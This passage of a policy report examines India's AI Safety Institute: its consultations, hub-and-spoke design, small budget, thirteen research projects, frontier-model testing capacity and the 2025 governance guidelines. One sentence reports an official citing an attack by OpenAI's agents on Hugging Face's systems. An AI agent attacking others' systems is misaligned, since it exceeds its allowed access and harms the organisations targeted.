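Chaudhuri attributes much of this scepticism to a belief that foreign institutes are mainly rule-making bodies. However, *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compared the functions of the network's members and found that only the EU's body had a regulatory role. Companies still had reason to worry about what a ministry might do with an institute's findings, even if the institute could not issue orders, because MeitY's March advisory had alarmed the industry despite having no binding force of its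 own. A rule keeping the institute at a distance from the ministry would have reassured them more than a promise that it was not a regulator.

The complaint about duplication is weaker. Several ministries could already make rules about AI, but that did not mean they had the skills to test a model. A single technical body could in principle serve all of them and spare each the cost of hiring its own specialists.

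Chaudhuri answered the charge of imitation by proposing something different, which "does not even need to be called an institute". He imagined a physical centre at a leading technology university or an incubator for social projects, connected to existing groups that specialised in different aspects of AI. Engineers from Kenya and Nauru could work there with colleagues from Germany and the United States on AI for fields such as agriculture, water and health. The centre would offer cheap computing power and adapt open-source language models with data from India and similar countries. The ministries would continue to handle regulation.

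He drew on India's experience with digital public infrastructure, where the government had built privacy protections into the technology itself. Indian officials call this a "techno-legal" approach, one that enforces rules through a system's design as well as through law.

The proposal would have separated research from regulation and given developing countries a practical reason to take part. Its weakness is its limited attention to safety. Chaudhuri wanted the centre to meet the safety needs set out at Bletchley, but he describes its labs, computing power and customised models in much more detail than any method for finding dangerous abilities. Several of its functions also overlap with other parts of the IndiaAI Mission. Such a centre could have done valuable work for farmers and hospitals but left the government unable to judge a frontier developer's safety claims.

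### The autumn consultation

MeitY held a consultation meeting on 7 October 2024, chaired by Abhishek Singh, the additional secretary who also ran the IndiaAI Mission. *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Odisha Bytes, 2024) reports that officials said the institute would help set standards, frameworks and guidelines without acting as a regulator or stifling innovation. The article relays a Hindustan Times report based on six people aware of the matter.

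Before the meeting, the ministry sent questions to a group that included Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI; the industry bodies Nasscom, Broadband India Forum and BSA; several Indian Institutes of Technology; the consultancies The Quantum Hub and The Dialogue; and the civil society organisations Access Now and Digital Empowerment Foundation. Sanzgiri (2024), in *BSA Provides Guidance on India AI Safety Institute*, names the same recipients.

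The questions covered the institute's core objectives, its structure, its strategic partners and ways to develop safety tools suited to "India's unique challenges". A second set covered how it could win support, maintain partnerships in India and abroad, and contribute to global discussions and standards. None covered whether India needed an institute. The ministry was already considering the institute's design while Chaudhuri's two camps were still arguing over whether to have one.

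One reply shows how widely the participants' views could differ. The Digital Empowerment Foundation, a New Delhi non-profit that works with marginalised communities, sent *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024) three days before the meeting. The foundation was most concerned about AI systems that make bad decisions because their training data are limited or missing. It wanted the institute to examine harm to users, such as bias and loss of privacy, and harm from producing AI, such as heavy use of natural resources and unethical data collection. It also proposed that civil society groups have at least 20% of the places in the institute's structure and that the ministries of labour, health and education share in its leadership.

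The foundation also proposed a safety committee for every innovation, with at least one outside member chosen from a list kept by the institute. Developers would need the committee's clearance before deployment. This would have brought back prior approval, the feature of the March advisory that companies had fought hardest, but with a committee deciding instead of the government. Clearance offers people protection before a faulty system harms them, but it could delay small developers, and India would have needed a very large number of qualified outsiders to staff a committee for each new product.

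Jameela Sahiba of The Dialogue, one of the organisations that had received MeitY's questions, set out a more modest plan in Tech Policy Press on 22 October. In *India's AI Safety Institute*, Sahiba (2024) recommended that the institute advise policymakers and companies as well as test systems and help set standards. Sahiba also recommended that it develop a safety framework for applications in sectors such as healthcare, finance and logistics, and study harms arising from India's social and linguistic diversity.

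An Indian institute that concentrated on applications could examine a hospital's diagnostic system without the cooperation of a foreign laboratory. It would also catch failures that depend on local conditions, which a general test of the underlying model may miss. But many applications can share one foreign model, and inspecting them one sector at a time may be a slow way to discover a hidden weakness in that model.

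Sahiba favoured a "hub-and-spoke" structure, in which a central office coordinates partner organisations. The government later chose a version of this design. Her proposed partners included start-ups, large companies, universities, civil society groups and government bodies. Companies know their own systems best, but an institute that relied on them would have to prevent them from influencing tests of their own products. She also asked for generous funding and leading researchers.

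Support for some kind of institute seems to have been fairly broad by then. Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*, an account of a discussion hosted by the law firm Ikigai Law, describes growing calls for one from industry leaders, policymakers, academics and think tanks. In *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World*, Sridhar (2024) asked whether such bodies were "helpful or hype". She noted reports that India's would develop toolkits for companies to evaluate AI and would exchange information with other countries.

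The question of regulation remained unsettled. In November, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, called for a balanced and proactive approach to regulation, according to Security Today's *Indian Govt to launch National AI Safety Institute soon*. He also said that existing laws had been reasonably effective against deepfakes during that year's elections, which weakened the case for a new deepfake law. On 21 November, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) were still asking in *India's Advance on AI Regulation* whether India needed new AI regulations and what they should look like.

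Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of Parliament, asked whether the government saw the institute as an adviser rather than a regulator, and whether there was a procedure for choosing its members. The junior minister Jitin Prasada answered neither question directly in his reply of 20 December, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). He listed the achievements of the IndiaAI Mission and confirmed that the government had consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies on the institute's "framework, scope, and operational model". He added that the consultation aimed to make the institute a "key pillar in advancing AI governance", which could describe either an adviser or a regulator. In October, officials had reportedly ruled out making it a regulator, but Prasada did not repeat that assurance to Parliament.

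### The network starts without India

By the time of Prasada's reply, the international network had first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* names ten initial members, counting the EU as one, and India is not among them. Scientists from governments outside the network were also due to attend, so non-members could follow at least some of the discussion.

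Two subjects on the agenda were close to India's interests. The first was synthetic content, which MeitY had tried to control through its advisories. Governments and philanthropic funders committed more than $11 million to research on it, including ways to trace the origin of digital content. The second was multilingual testing. American, British and Singaporean experts had run the network's first joint exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, testing its general academic knowledge, its multilingual abilities and its tendency to invent facts when working from a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Meta had released the model's weights, so Indian researchers could have run similar tests, but they had no part in deciding how the members would reconcile their methods.

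India's lack of an institute does not adequately explain its absence, because members did not need one. In its mission statement of 21 November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices", a looser requirement than having an institute. Australia and Kenya both became members, although CSIS noted shortly before the meeting that neither had clearly said whether it would establish an institute.

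India's failure to sign the leaders' statement in Seoul does not explain much about its absence from the network either, since Kenya joined without having signed it. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) found that the network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible, and described it as more a gathering of different bodies than an organisation. Membership in such an arrangement depends largely on whom the existing participants invite and who wants to join.

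The participants had some reasons to keep the group small. New members may have less expertise or weaker cybersecurity, which makes it harder to share sensitive findings, although a larger network can spread common standards and notice risks that its founders miss. Adan and colleagues suggested an associate tier for countries whose safety work was just beginning. CSIS proposed requiring applicants to show they could make a useful technical contribution, and recommended partnerships with groups such as GPAI, the OECD and the G20 for countries that could not yet do so. India would have fitted the associate tier well in 2024, and it already belonged to GPAI and the G20.

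The timing also worked against India. The American secretaries of commerce and state confirmed the initial membership in September, when Chaudhuri still found little clarity in Delhi about an institute and MeitY had not held its consultation. A government that is undecided about an institute is less likely to press for membership. But Australia and Kenya had not settled their plans either, so indecision alone cannot explain why they became members and India did not. It is unclear whether the organisers passed over India or India showed no interest in joining.

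## The IndiaAI Safety Institute, from announcement to late 2026

Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, six weeks after Prasada had left Parliament's questions about it unanswered. The announcement was a small part of a press event on computing power. The official account, the Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), deals mainly with a national pool of 18,693 GPUs and plans for Indian foundation models, the general models on which developers build applications. Vaishnaw also told reporters that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek could run on Indian servers after security checks. The account does not specify who would carry out those checks.

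The institute was to follow a techno-legal approach and do research with Indian datasets, taking account of the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. The IndiaAI Mission would "incubate" it, but the mission is temporary. It has a four-year sunset clause according to the January announcement, and a five-year budget from 2024 according to MeitY. Either way, the institute will need another host before the end of the decade unless the government extends the mission.

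The mandate has four parts, which IndiaAI, the MeitY division that runs the mission, lists on its website:

- research and development on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce AI risks;
- frameworks, guidelines, protocols and best practices designed for India;
- training and awareness programmes;
- preparing India for "next-generation AI systems".

Only the last part clearly relates to frontier AI, and IndiaAI does not explain what the preparation would involve. The mandate gives the institute no power to approve a model, demand information from a developer or impose a penalty. In practice, the institute would advise and do research and leave regulation to others, which answers the question O'Brien had put to the government in December 2024.

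The government described the testing role more directly after it published its AI governance guidelines in November 2025. It listed the institute among the bodies that would implement them. Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*, which reprints an official release, lists the institute's tasks as researching safety, developing standards, testing AI systems and evaluating emerging risks.

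### How the hub and spoke design works

Under India's hub-and-spoke design, a central office would assign most of the technical work to other organisations, whereas Britain's institute employs its own technical staff.

IndiaAI opened a call for partners on 9 May 2025. Universities, research bodies, start-ups, companies, trusts and government agencies could apply if they had technical expertise in AI, suitable infrastructure and no legal bar. The call was open to "legal entities under Indian law", so the Indian subsidiary of a foreign AI developer could apparently have applied. Each applicant could submit one proposal, and IndiaAI encouraged joint applications in which each organisation had a clear role. IndiaAI extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July without giving a reason on the call's web page.

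Each successful applicant would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", a unit within its own organisation that works on the institute's behalf. The hub would assign work to the cells according to each partner's expertise and the kind of help it had offered in its application. The hub could also change a cell's tasks as the technology developed, without a new call for partners.

Suppose the hub wanted to test whether chatbots give dangerous medical advice in Tamil and Bengali. It could ask a cell with medical expertise to write the questions and define what counts as a dangerous answer. Cells in Tamil Nadu and West Bengal could then translate the questions and put them to the chatbots. The hub would have to make sure both cells used the same settings and scoring rules.

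Under this design, the government does not have to compete with technology companies to recruit a large research staff, and academics can contribute without leaving their universities. But a cell's researchers also answer to their own employer, which may value published papers more than routine testing.

There appears to be no public list of the partners IndiaAI selected. The universities and companies running its research projects won their grants through separate competitions, though they are sometimes assumed to be the institute's partners. Some may also have applied to host a cell.

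### Money and staff

The government does not appear to have published a separate budget for the institute, but it has published one for Safe and Trusted AI, the strand of the mission to which the institute belongs. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), Prasada's reply to Parliament on 7 February 2025, puts that budget at Rs 20.46 crore (204.6 million rupees) over five years. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a parliamentary report from March 2026, gives the same figure.

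The safety budget of Rs 20.46 crore is about 0.2% of the mission's total. Computing capacity receives Rs 4,563 crore, and overheads and contingencies receive Rs 102.69 crore, five times the safety budget. At the exchange rate when the mission launched, the safety budget was about $2.5 million, or $500,000 a year. The American centre receives 20 times as much each year.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Universities already pay their professors, and the mission's computing budget could pay for chips for safety tests. But the strand also has to fund 13 research projects. If the whole sum were split equally among them, each would receive about Rs 1.6 crore over five years and nothing would remain for a central team.

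Officials gave neither a director's name nor staff numbers in the January 2025 announcement, the call for partners or their July 2026 account to Parliament. The contact address on the call for partners belonged to a fellow working on the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which suggests that IndiaAI was using existing staff to start the institute.

### The research projects

IndiaAI chose the first eight projects before Vaishnaw announced the institute. By then it had also opened a second competition, on 10 December 2024, covering watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. A committee of experts selected five of more than 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (October 2025).

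In the table, IIT stands for Indian Institute of Technology, IIIT for Indian Institute of Information Technology, and TEC for the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body.

| Institutions | Subject |
|---|---|
| IIT Jodhpur | Machine unlearning in generative models |
| IIT Roorkee | Synthetic data to reduce bias in datasets |
| National Institute of Technology Raipur | Reducing bias in healthcare systems |
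| Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, Pune; Mindgraph Technology | Explainable and privacy-preserving AI for security |
| IIT Delhi; IIIT Delhi; IIT Dharwad; TEC | Privacy-preserving machine learning |
| IIIT Delhi; TEC | Nishpaksh, a tool for assessing fairness |
| Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, for auditing algorithms with public participation |
| Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham; TEC | Track-LLM, for transparency and risk assessment of language models |
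| IIT Jodhpur; IIT Madras | Saakshya, for detecting deepfakes |
| IIT Mandi; Directorate of Forensic Services, Himachal Pradesh | AI Vishleshak, for detecting deepfakes and forged signatures |
| IIT Kharagpur | Real-time detection of fake voices |
| Digital Futures Lab; Karya | Gender bias in language models for agriculture |
| Globals ITES; IIIT Dharwad | Anvil, for security testing of generative AI |

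Three of the five newer projects concern deepfakes, which MeitY had been trying to control since its 2023 advisory. A detector learns to recognise traces that known generators leave in a recording, so it may fail on the output of a new generator. The full title of the AI Vishleshak project includes "domain generalization" (keeping a detector accurate on unfamiliar kinds of material) and "adversarial robustness" (resisting forgers who alter a fake to get it past the detector).

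IIT Jodhpur's machine unlearning project aims to remove the influence of specific data from trained models. India's data protection act gives people a right to have their data erased, but deleting a record from a database does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the record, which for a large model can cost about as much as the original training.

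Machine unlearning looks for a cheaper change that produces nearly the same result. One common method divides the data into a "forget set" and a "retain set", then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make this quantity as small as possible:

error on the retain set − λ × error on the forget set

The minus sign rewards the model for getting worse on the material it should forget, while the first term keeps it accurate on everything else. λ (lambda) sets the balance. If it is too high, the model loses related knowledge it should have kept, and if it is too low, traces of the unwanted data remain.

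It is hard to check that the data have really gone. Testers can compare the altered model with one trained without that data, or rephrase their questions to see whether the information comes back. In India they would also need to ask in several languages, because a model that no longer gives an answer in English may still give it in Hindi. The same technique could remove dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for making a toxin, but someone with the model's weights can sometimes restore it with a little further training. The government's accounts of the IIT Jodhpur project include its title and host but no results.

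The project on farming advice is closer to the institute's stated focus on Indian conditions. Its full title promises "digital public goods" for benchmarking, meaning tests that anyone can use for free. A standard way to measure gender bias is to give a model pairs of questions that are identical except for the farmer's gender, score both answers and average the differences:

gap = (1/n) × Σ (score for the man − score for the woman)

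If a model mentions bank loans in 70 of 100 answers to men who ask about buying a tractor, and in 55 of 100 answers to women who ask the same thing, the gap is 15 percentage points. Testers would repeat each question, since a model can answer the same one differently each time.

Translating an American test would not be enough for this project, because Hindi verb forms often show whether the speaker is a man or a woman. A farmer can therefore reveal her gender to a chatbot without mentioning it, and an English version of her question would omit that information. The government has not reported any results from this project either.

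### The institute's status

Official descriptions of the institute contradict each other. IndiaAI wrote in its call for partners that the institute "has been established". Before the February 2026 summit, the government made the same claim in a statement carried by The Morung Express in *India to host AI impact summit 2026*, and presented the research projects as the institute's work. In March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute as already "working to build AI safety, security, and trust".

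But in a written reply to Parliament on 29 July 2026, Prasada said that the institute "is being established", according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, went further on 7 October at India Mobile Congress, a technology conference in New Delhi, saying that the mission had 13 safety projects and meant to add more once the institute is formally constituted, as Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported. The newspaper paraphrased this remark, but it is consistent with the July reply.

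The later statements deserve more weight because Shrivastava helps run the programme the institute belongs to, and ministers answer to Parliament for the accuracy of their replies. The earlier claims make sense if "established" meant that the government had approved the idea, given it a mandate and begun looking for partners. By October 2026, India therefore had a safety research programme and a plan for an institute, but had not formally constituted the institute. No announcement appears to have changed this by early December.

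Shrivastava did not specify whether India would create the institute by passing a law, issuing an executive order, or registering a society or non-profit company. The choice will affect whether the institute can hire its own staff, hold its own budget and sign confidentiality agreements, and how easily a minister could suppress an inconvenient finding. The delay also affects plans for new projects. The total has stayed at 13 since October 2025, and the mission has tied its plans for more to the institute's formal establishment.

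Some Indian commentators treated the institute as something the country still lacked. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times on 1 October 2026, warned that if India waited, others would decide what AI safety meant for the developing world.

### What it would take to test a foreign frontier model

Suppose an American company is about to release a model that can find unknown flaws in software, and MeitY wants to know within a month how much the model would help someone attack an Indian payment system.

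India would first need an agreement with the developer to examine the model before release or with its safeguards reduced. There is no public sign that the institute has one. Until the institute has its own legal form, MeitY or the state-owned Digital India Corporation, which houses IndiaAI, would presumably have to sign on its behalf.

India does have something to offer developers in return for cooperating on testing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, an American developer, would open an Indian AI lab in early 2027 to work with public and non-profit institutions on services, health, agriculture and cyber defence. The lab adds to Anthropic's commercial reasons for cooperating, but it gives the institutions no right to inspect the models it helps them use. India would have to negotiate that right separately.

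Computing power would be the easiest requirement to meet. A closed model normally runs on the developer's servers, so the Indian testers would need little more than a secure connection and ordinary computers. To test an open-weight model, they would need chips in India, but fewer than the national facility has.

Take an open model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The weights alone would fill about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100, one of the chips in the national facility, has 80 gigabytes, so two servers with eight chips each would hold the model and leave some working space. The Press Information Bureau gave the facility's price in February 2026 as 65 rupees per GPU per hour. If that price applied to H100s, running all 16 without a break for 30 days would cost:

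16 × 65 × 720 hours = 748,800 rupees

That is less than 0.4% of the five-year safety budget. The job would take 11,520 GPU hours. By August 2026 the mission had approved more than 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). A serious test might need ten copies of the model running at once so that agents could attempt long tasks many times. India could afford that too.

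Security would be much harder. A developer that lends an unreleased model wants to know who can use it, where they work and what happens to the results. The payment companies would be equally careful about showing their weaknesses to outsiders. On its web page for the call, IndiaAI asked partners for expertise and infrastructure but did not mention security clearance. A network of universities and start-ups also has more places to break into than a single guarded building. The hub could reduce the risk by giving sensitive tests to one or two cells with vetted staff and isolated computers, while the others work on public models.

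The last requirement is skilled staff. India has relevant specialists outside the institute. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told Parliament that the C3i Hub at IIT Kanpur works on the cybersecurity of physical infrastructure and has built tools for analysing malicious software. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, has issued advice on attacks against AI systems. Someone would still have to bring these specialists together, teach them to get a model's best performance, and make sure they don't conclude that a model is harmless because a test was badly designed.

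India could therefore supply the chips and probably find the experts. There is no public evidence that it has an access agreement, a secure testing site or a standing team, and it could not assemble all three in a month. If the model had open weights, a good university group could start testing it without waiting for the institute. Otherwise, MeitY would have to rely on the developer's account or on whatever the American and British institutes chose to share.

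### The dispute over benchmarks and local focus

At the October conference where Shrivastava spoke, Mayank Vatsa, a senior professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets different teams compare models. Vatsa added that none of the scientific models used benchmarks developed independently in India, Business Standard reported. He is something of an insider, since his university leads two of the 13 projects.

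His complaint, taken literally, is overstated. In 2024 researchers led from IIT Bombay published IndiBias, a benchmark for social bias in the Indian context that covers caste, religion, gender and region, among other subjects. It contains 800 pairs of sentences in English and Hindi. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other changes the group or the description. Testers check which sentence a language model assigns a higher probability. For a model with no systematic preference, that should be the stereotype in about half the pairs.

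Whether IndiBias counts as an answer to Vatsa depends on what he meant by safety and independence. Part of it was adapted from CrowS-Pairs, an American dataset, with Indian examples added. It also measures prejudice, which many Indian researchers include in AI safety but the British institute excludes from its remit. Vatsa has a stronger point if he meant tests for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. None of the 13 projects has a title that suggests such a test. Anvil comes closest, but penetration testing usually looks for ways to attack an AI system, whereas a dangerous-capability test measures what the system could help someone do to others.

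The institute's defenders can reply that this is a sensible division of labour. Britain and the United States already test frontier models for severe risks, with far more money and better access. They are much less likely to find that a health chatbot gives worse advice in Odia or that a lending system penalises certain castes. These failures could harm many Indians without any dramatic misuse, and finding them takes people who know the languages and institutions. Spreading the work across universities also makes sense, since no single campus has native speakers of every major Indian language and experts in farming, medicine and credit.

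Some people in industry also favour an Indian approach. Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) reports that experts want a framework distinct from the American and European ones that mixes voluntary and binding measures. They emphasise the dangers of deepfakes and cyberattacks. Deepfakes fit the institute's present projects well, but cyberattacks fit less well because a flaw in widely used software is equally dangerous in any country.

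Shrivastava's examples raise the same difficulty. When he called for proper regulation and guardrails, he cited Anthropic's Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Both examples concern what advanced models can do, regardless of the language their users speak. The August column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (Business Standard, 2026) also treated frontier AI as a systemic risk and called for stronger evaluation in India.

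The local focus suits most of the institute's work, but it leaves India dependent on foreign governments for warnings about the most capable models. Those governments may share results late, or only in part, when the findings affect their own security. A small central team with secure access to frontier models would reduce that dependence without requiring India to copy the British institute. The distributed cells could keep working on languages and applications, where India has more to contribute than most countries.

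### India and the international network

India has still not joined the international network of safety institutes, although MeitY could name an existing office to take part before the institute is formally established.

In September 2025, India joined a narrower group, an international network of regulators for AI in health. This fits the priorities India has pursued since 2018, and cooperation on medical AI could help Indian officials judge whether a diagnostic tool tested abroad will work on Indian patients. However, membership does not give India access to unreleased frontier models.

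## The November 2025 guidelines and the decision against a general AI law

The safety institute was meant to be one part of a larger system, which the government set out on 5 November 2025 in the India AI Governance Guidelines. The guidelines, written by a committee, are voluntary. They recommend that India apply its existing laws to AI, amend those laws where they fall short and do without a separate AI law for now.

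### How the guidelines were made

Work on the guidelines began in November 2023, when an advisory group under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser set up a subcommittee on AI governance. Balaraman Ravindran, who runs the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, headed the subcommittee, according to *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a note from the US–India business group USISPF. MeitY published the subcommittee's draft in the first week of January 2025. The public initially had until 27 January to comment (Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*), but IndiaAI gives the closing date as 27 February. Government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals sent more than 2,500 submissions.

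Some of the replies disagreed about what the problem was. The Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) argued that "AI" was really advanced machine learning, which had been in use for 30 years, and that many of the worries about it applied to digital technology in general. On that view, general laws should be able to deal with most of them. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), an Indian digital rights group, wanted "enforceable legal standards". IFF (2025) wrote that self-regulation and broad principles were a useful start but could not guarantee people's rights. The Centre for Internet & Society addressed the subcommittee's decision not to define AI.

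In July 2025 MeitY formed a new committee, again under Ravindran, to review the comments and write the final text. Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the software industry group iSPIRT, joined him from the earlier subcommittee. The other members were mostly officials, plus a law firm partner and Amlan Mohanty, who had asked with Sahu in 2024 whether India needed new AI regulations. The membership list includes no one from a civil liberties or consumer organisation.

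The committee changed the draft in several ways. It took its principles from an August report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, which came out seven months after the draft. It also added a definition of AI, though only in the glossary, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions.

The final guidelines also changed the institutions proposed in the draft. *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (Rishikaa and Singh, 2025) says the draft proposed a permanent coordination committee of ministries that would also include people from outside government, with a technical secretariat inside MeitY. Inc42 reported that the secretariat would have set up a database of AI incidents. The final text puts outside experts on a separate advisory committee and gives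 much of the technical work to the safety institute, which Vaishnaw had announced about three weeks after the draft came out.

### Seven principles and an undated plan

The committee called its seven principles "sutras":

- trust is the foundation, because people will not adopt AI without it;
- people first, which means human oversight and, as far as possible, final human control;
- innovation over restraint;
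- fairness and equity, especially for marginalised communities;
- accountability, with responsibilities that depend on each party's function and the risk of harm;
- understandable by design, so that users and regulators get explanations they can follow;
- safety, resilience and sustainability, including a preference for smaller models that use fewer resources.

The third is the most distinctive. "All other things being equal", the committee wrote, responsible innovation should come before "cautionary restraint". Read strictly, this doesn't apply where there is a serious risk, because other things are then not equal. The committee went further in its advice to regulators, telling them to prioritise "real and present harm" or threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they are necessary. NITI Aayog's 2018 liability scheme was similarly weighted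 towards harm that had already occurred.

The recommendations cover six areas: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. Those in the first two largely extend the IndiaAI Mission. For example, the committee wanted tax rebates and subsidised chips for small businesses, and training for police officers who investigate crimes committed with AI. On regulation, it said existing laws urgently needed review. It cited the law against prenatal sex selection, among others, because a model that reads radiology images could also reveal the sex of a foetus. It also favoured changing copyright law so that developers could train models on protected work, with safeguards for the owners.

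The guidelines' action plan has short-, medium- and long-term stages but no dates. The short-term stage includes new institutions, a risk classification for India, a search for gaps in the law and clear rules on liability. The medium-term stage includes common standards, a working incident database and amendments to existing laws. The long-term stage includes new laws for emerging risks.

### Liability, incident reports and voluntary measures

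The committee favoured "graded" liability, in which a party's responsibility depends on its function, the level of risk it could anticipate and the care it took. If a clinic bought a diagnostic model, switched off the warning that tells doctors to check uncertain results, and missed a cancer, the clinic would presumably carry most of the responsibility because it had disabled the developer's safeguard. More of the responsibility would shift to the developer if it knew that the model performed badly on the clinic's type of scanner and did not disclose this. The committee did not decide who would have to prove such facts, and a patient would have great difficulty proving what a developer knew.

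Existing law is unclear about who counts as a developer, deployer or user of AI. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects an intermediary from liability for other people's content, provided it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient or modify the content. Chatbots generate their own answers, and the committee thought many systems of this kind would fall outside the protection. It recommended amending the act to define the duties of each group.

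It also noted that the RBI's committee had suggested a "tolerant" attitude to first-time or one-off errors in finance. Ravindran's committee did not fully adopt this idea, and stressed both the rule of law and room for innovation. Tolerating first errors is harder to justify for software than for a bank clerk, since a model can repeat the same error on thousands of applications before anyone notices.

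The incident database is supposed to provide evidence of such harms. Regulators and other authorised bodies would keep local databases in a common format, and a national system would collect data from them. Organisations could report their own failures confidentially and without the threat of penalties. Officials would use the reports to identify common harms in India and build a risk classification around them.

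A company that expects a fine has reason to hide a failure, so the promise of no penalties should bring in more reports. But a voluntary system will still miss incidents that companies don't notice or choose not to report. India's rules for cybersecurity are already stricter. Since 2022, CERT-In has required organisations to report incidents within six hours.

For most other risks, the committee relied on voluntary measures, such as codes of practice, technical standards, public commitments and audits. It proposed to reward companies that adopted them with government certification, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, where they could test products with some legal immunity. It expected pressure from competitors, campaigners and parliamentary committees to help enforce the measures. Regulators could make some of them compulsory as the industry matured.

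### The techno-legal approach

The techno-legal approach builds legal requirements into a system's design so that, in the committee's words, "digital architecture enforces what law requires". The idea had influential support from iSPIRT, Sharma's group, which had published its own paper on techno-legal regulation two months before the guidelines came out.

The committee's main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which India first used in finance. When a customer agrees to share bank records with a lender, the system creates a digital "consent token". The token authorises the transfer, and its record can be checked later to confirm that the customer gave permission. A version for AI would apply similar controls, along with privacy-preserving tools, to the personal data used to train models.

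The committee acknowledged that privacy tools can make a model perform worse on some tests, and that controls on training data have little effect on what people do with the finished model. It therefore wanted audits and sector rules as well.

This approach works best when software can check compliance, such as by confirming that a consent token exists or that an image carries a valid digital label. Fairness is much harder to automate, because people disagree about what it requires. A lender could aim to approve the same share of men and women, or the same share of the men and women who would repay. If men and women repay at different rates, meeting one target can mean missing the other. Someone with legal authority has to choose between the targets before an engineer can build one into a system.

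### Who was supposed to do what

The committee wanted an AI Governance Group to set policy across government, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) to advise it, and the safety institute to test systems and draft standards. Regulators such as the RBI would keep the power to enforce rules. If criminals began using cloned voices to empty bank accounts, for example, the institute could measure how well detection tools worked and TPEC could set out the options. The governance group could then choose a policy, and the RBI could impose duties on banks.

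The government created the first of the new bodies, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), five months later, on 13 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*. The longer name reflects a wider job. The group is also to assess the effect of AI on employment and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

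The committee had suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair of the body, but Vaishnaw took the post himself (Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*), with Prasada as his deputy, as Marketing Mind reported. A minister can get other departments to act more easily than a scientific adviser can. But Vaishnaw also runs the programme that promotes Indian AI, so he is responsible both for expanding the industry and for deciding when to restrain it.

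The government also left out the regulators on the committee's list. IAPP notes that the RBI, the securities and telecoms regulators, the Competition Commission and the Data Protection Board have no seats on AIGEG. Regulators do keep their roles in their own fields, as IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* says, but the guidelines depend on them for nearly all enforcement, and AIGEG will have to coordinate them from outside.

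TPEC followed on 18 April (News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026)). MeitY's secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant, chairs it, and its members include academics from two IITs and representatives of three industry bodies. Tech Observer reported at the time that the government had not announced TPEC's first meetings. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that either AIGEG or TPEC has met, though both may have met without publicity. In October, the safety institute had still not been formally constituted.

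### A biased lending model

Suppose a digital lender uses a model to score loan applications. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar incomes and repayment records, the lender approves 600 men and 480 women. A woman it rejected suspects discrimination.

The November 2025 guidelines make the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) and the finance ministry responsible for AI in finance. The RBI's 2022 digital lending guidelines require transparency, consent and accountability in automated decisions. The drafting committee wrote that the 2022 guidelines "are now expected" to include disclosure duties for AI credit scoring and fairness audits, but it cited no binding rule that already imposes these on lenders. The RBI committee's proposals, including board-approved AI policies for lenders and reports of biased outcomes, were only recommendations.

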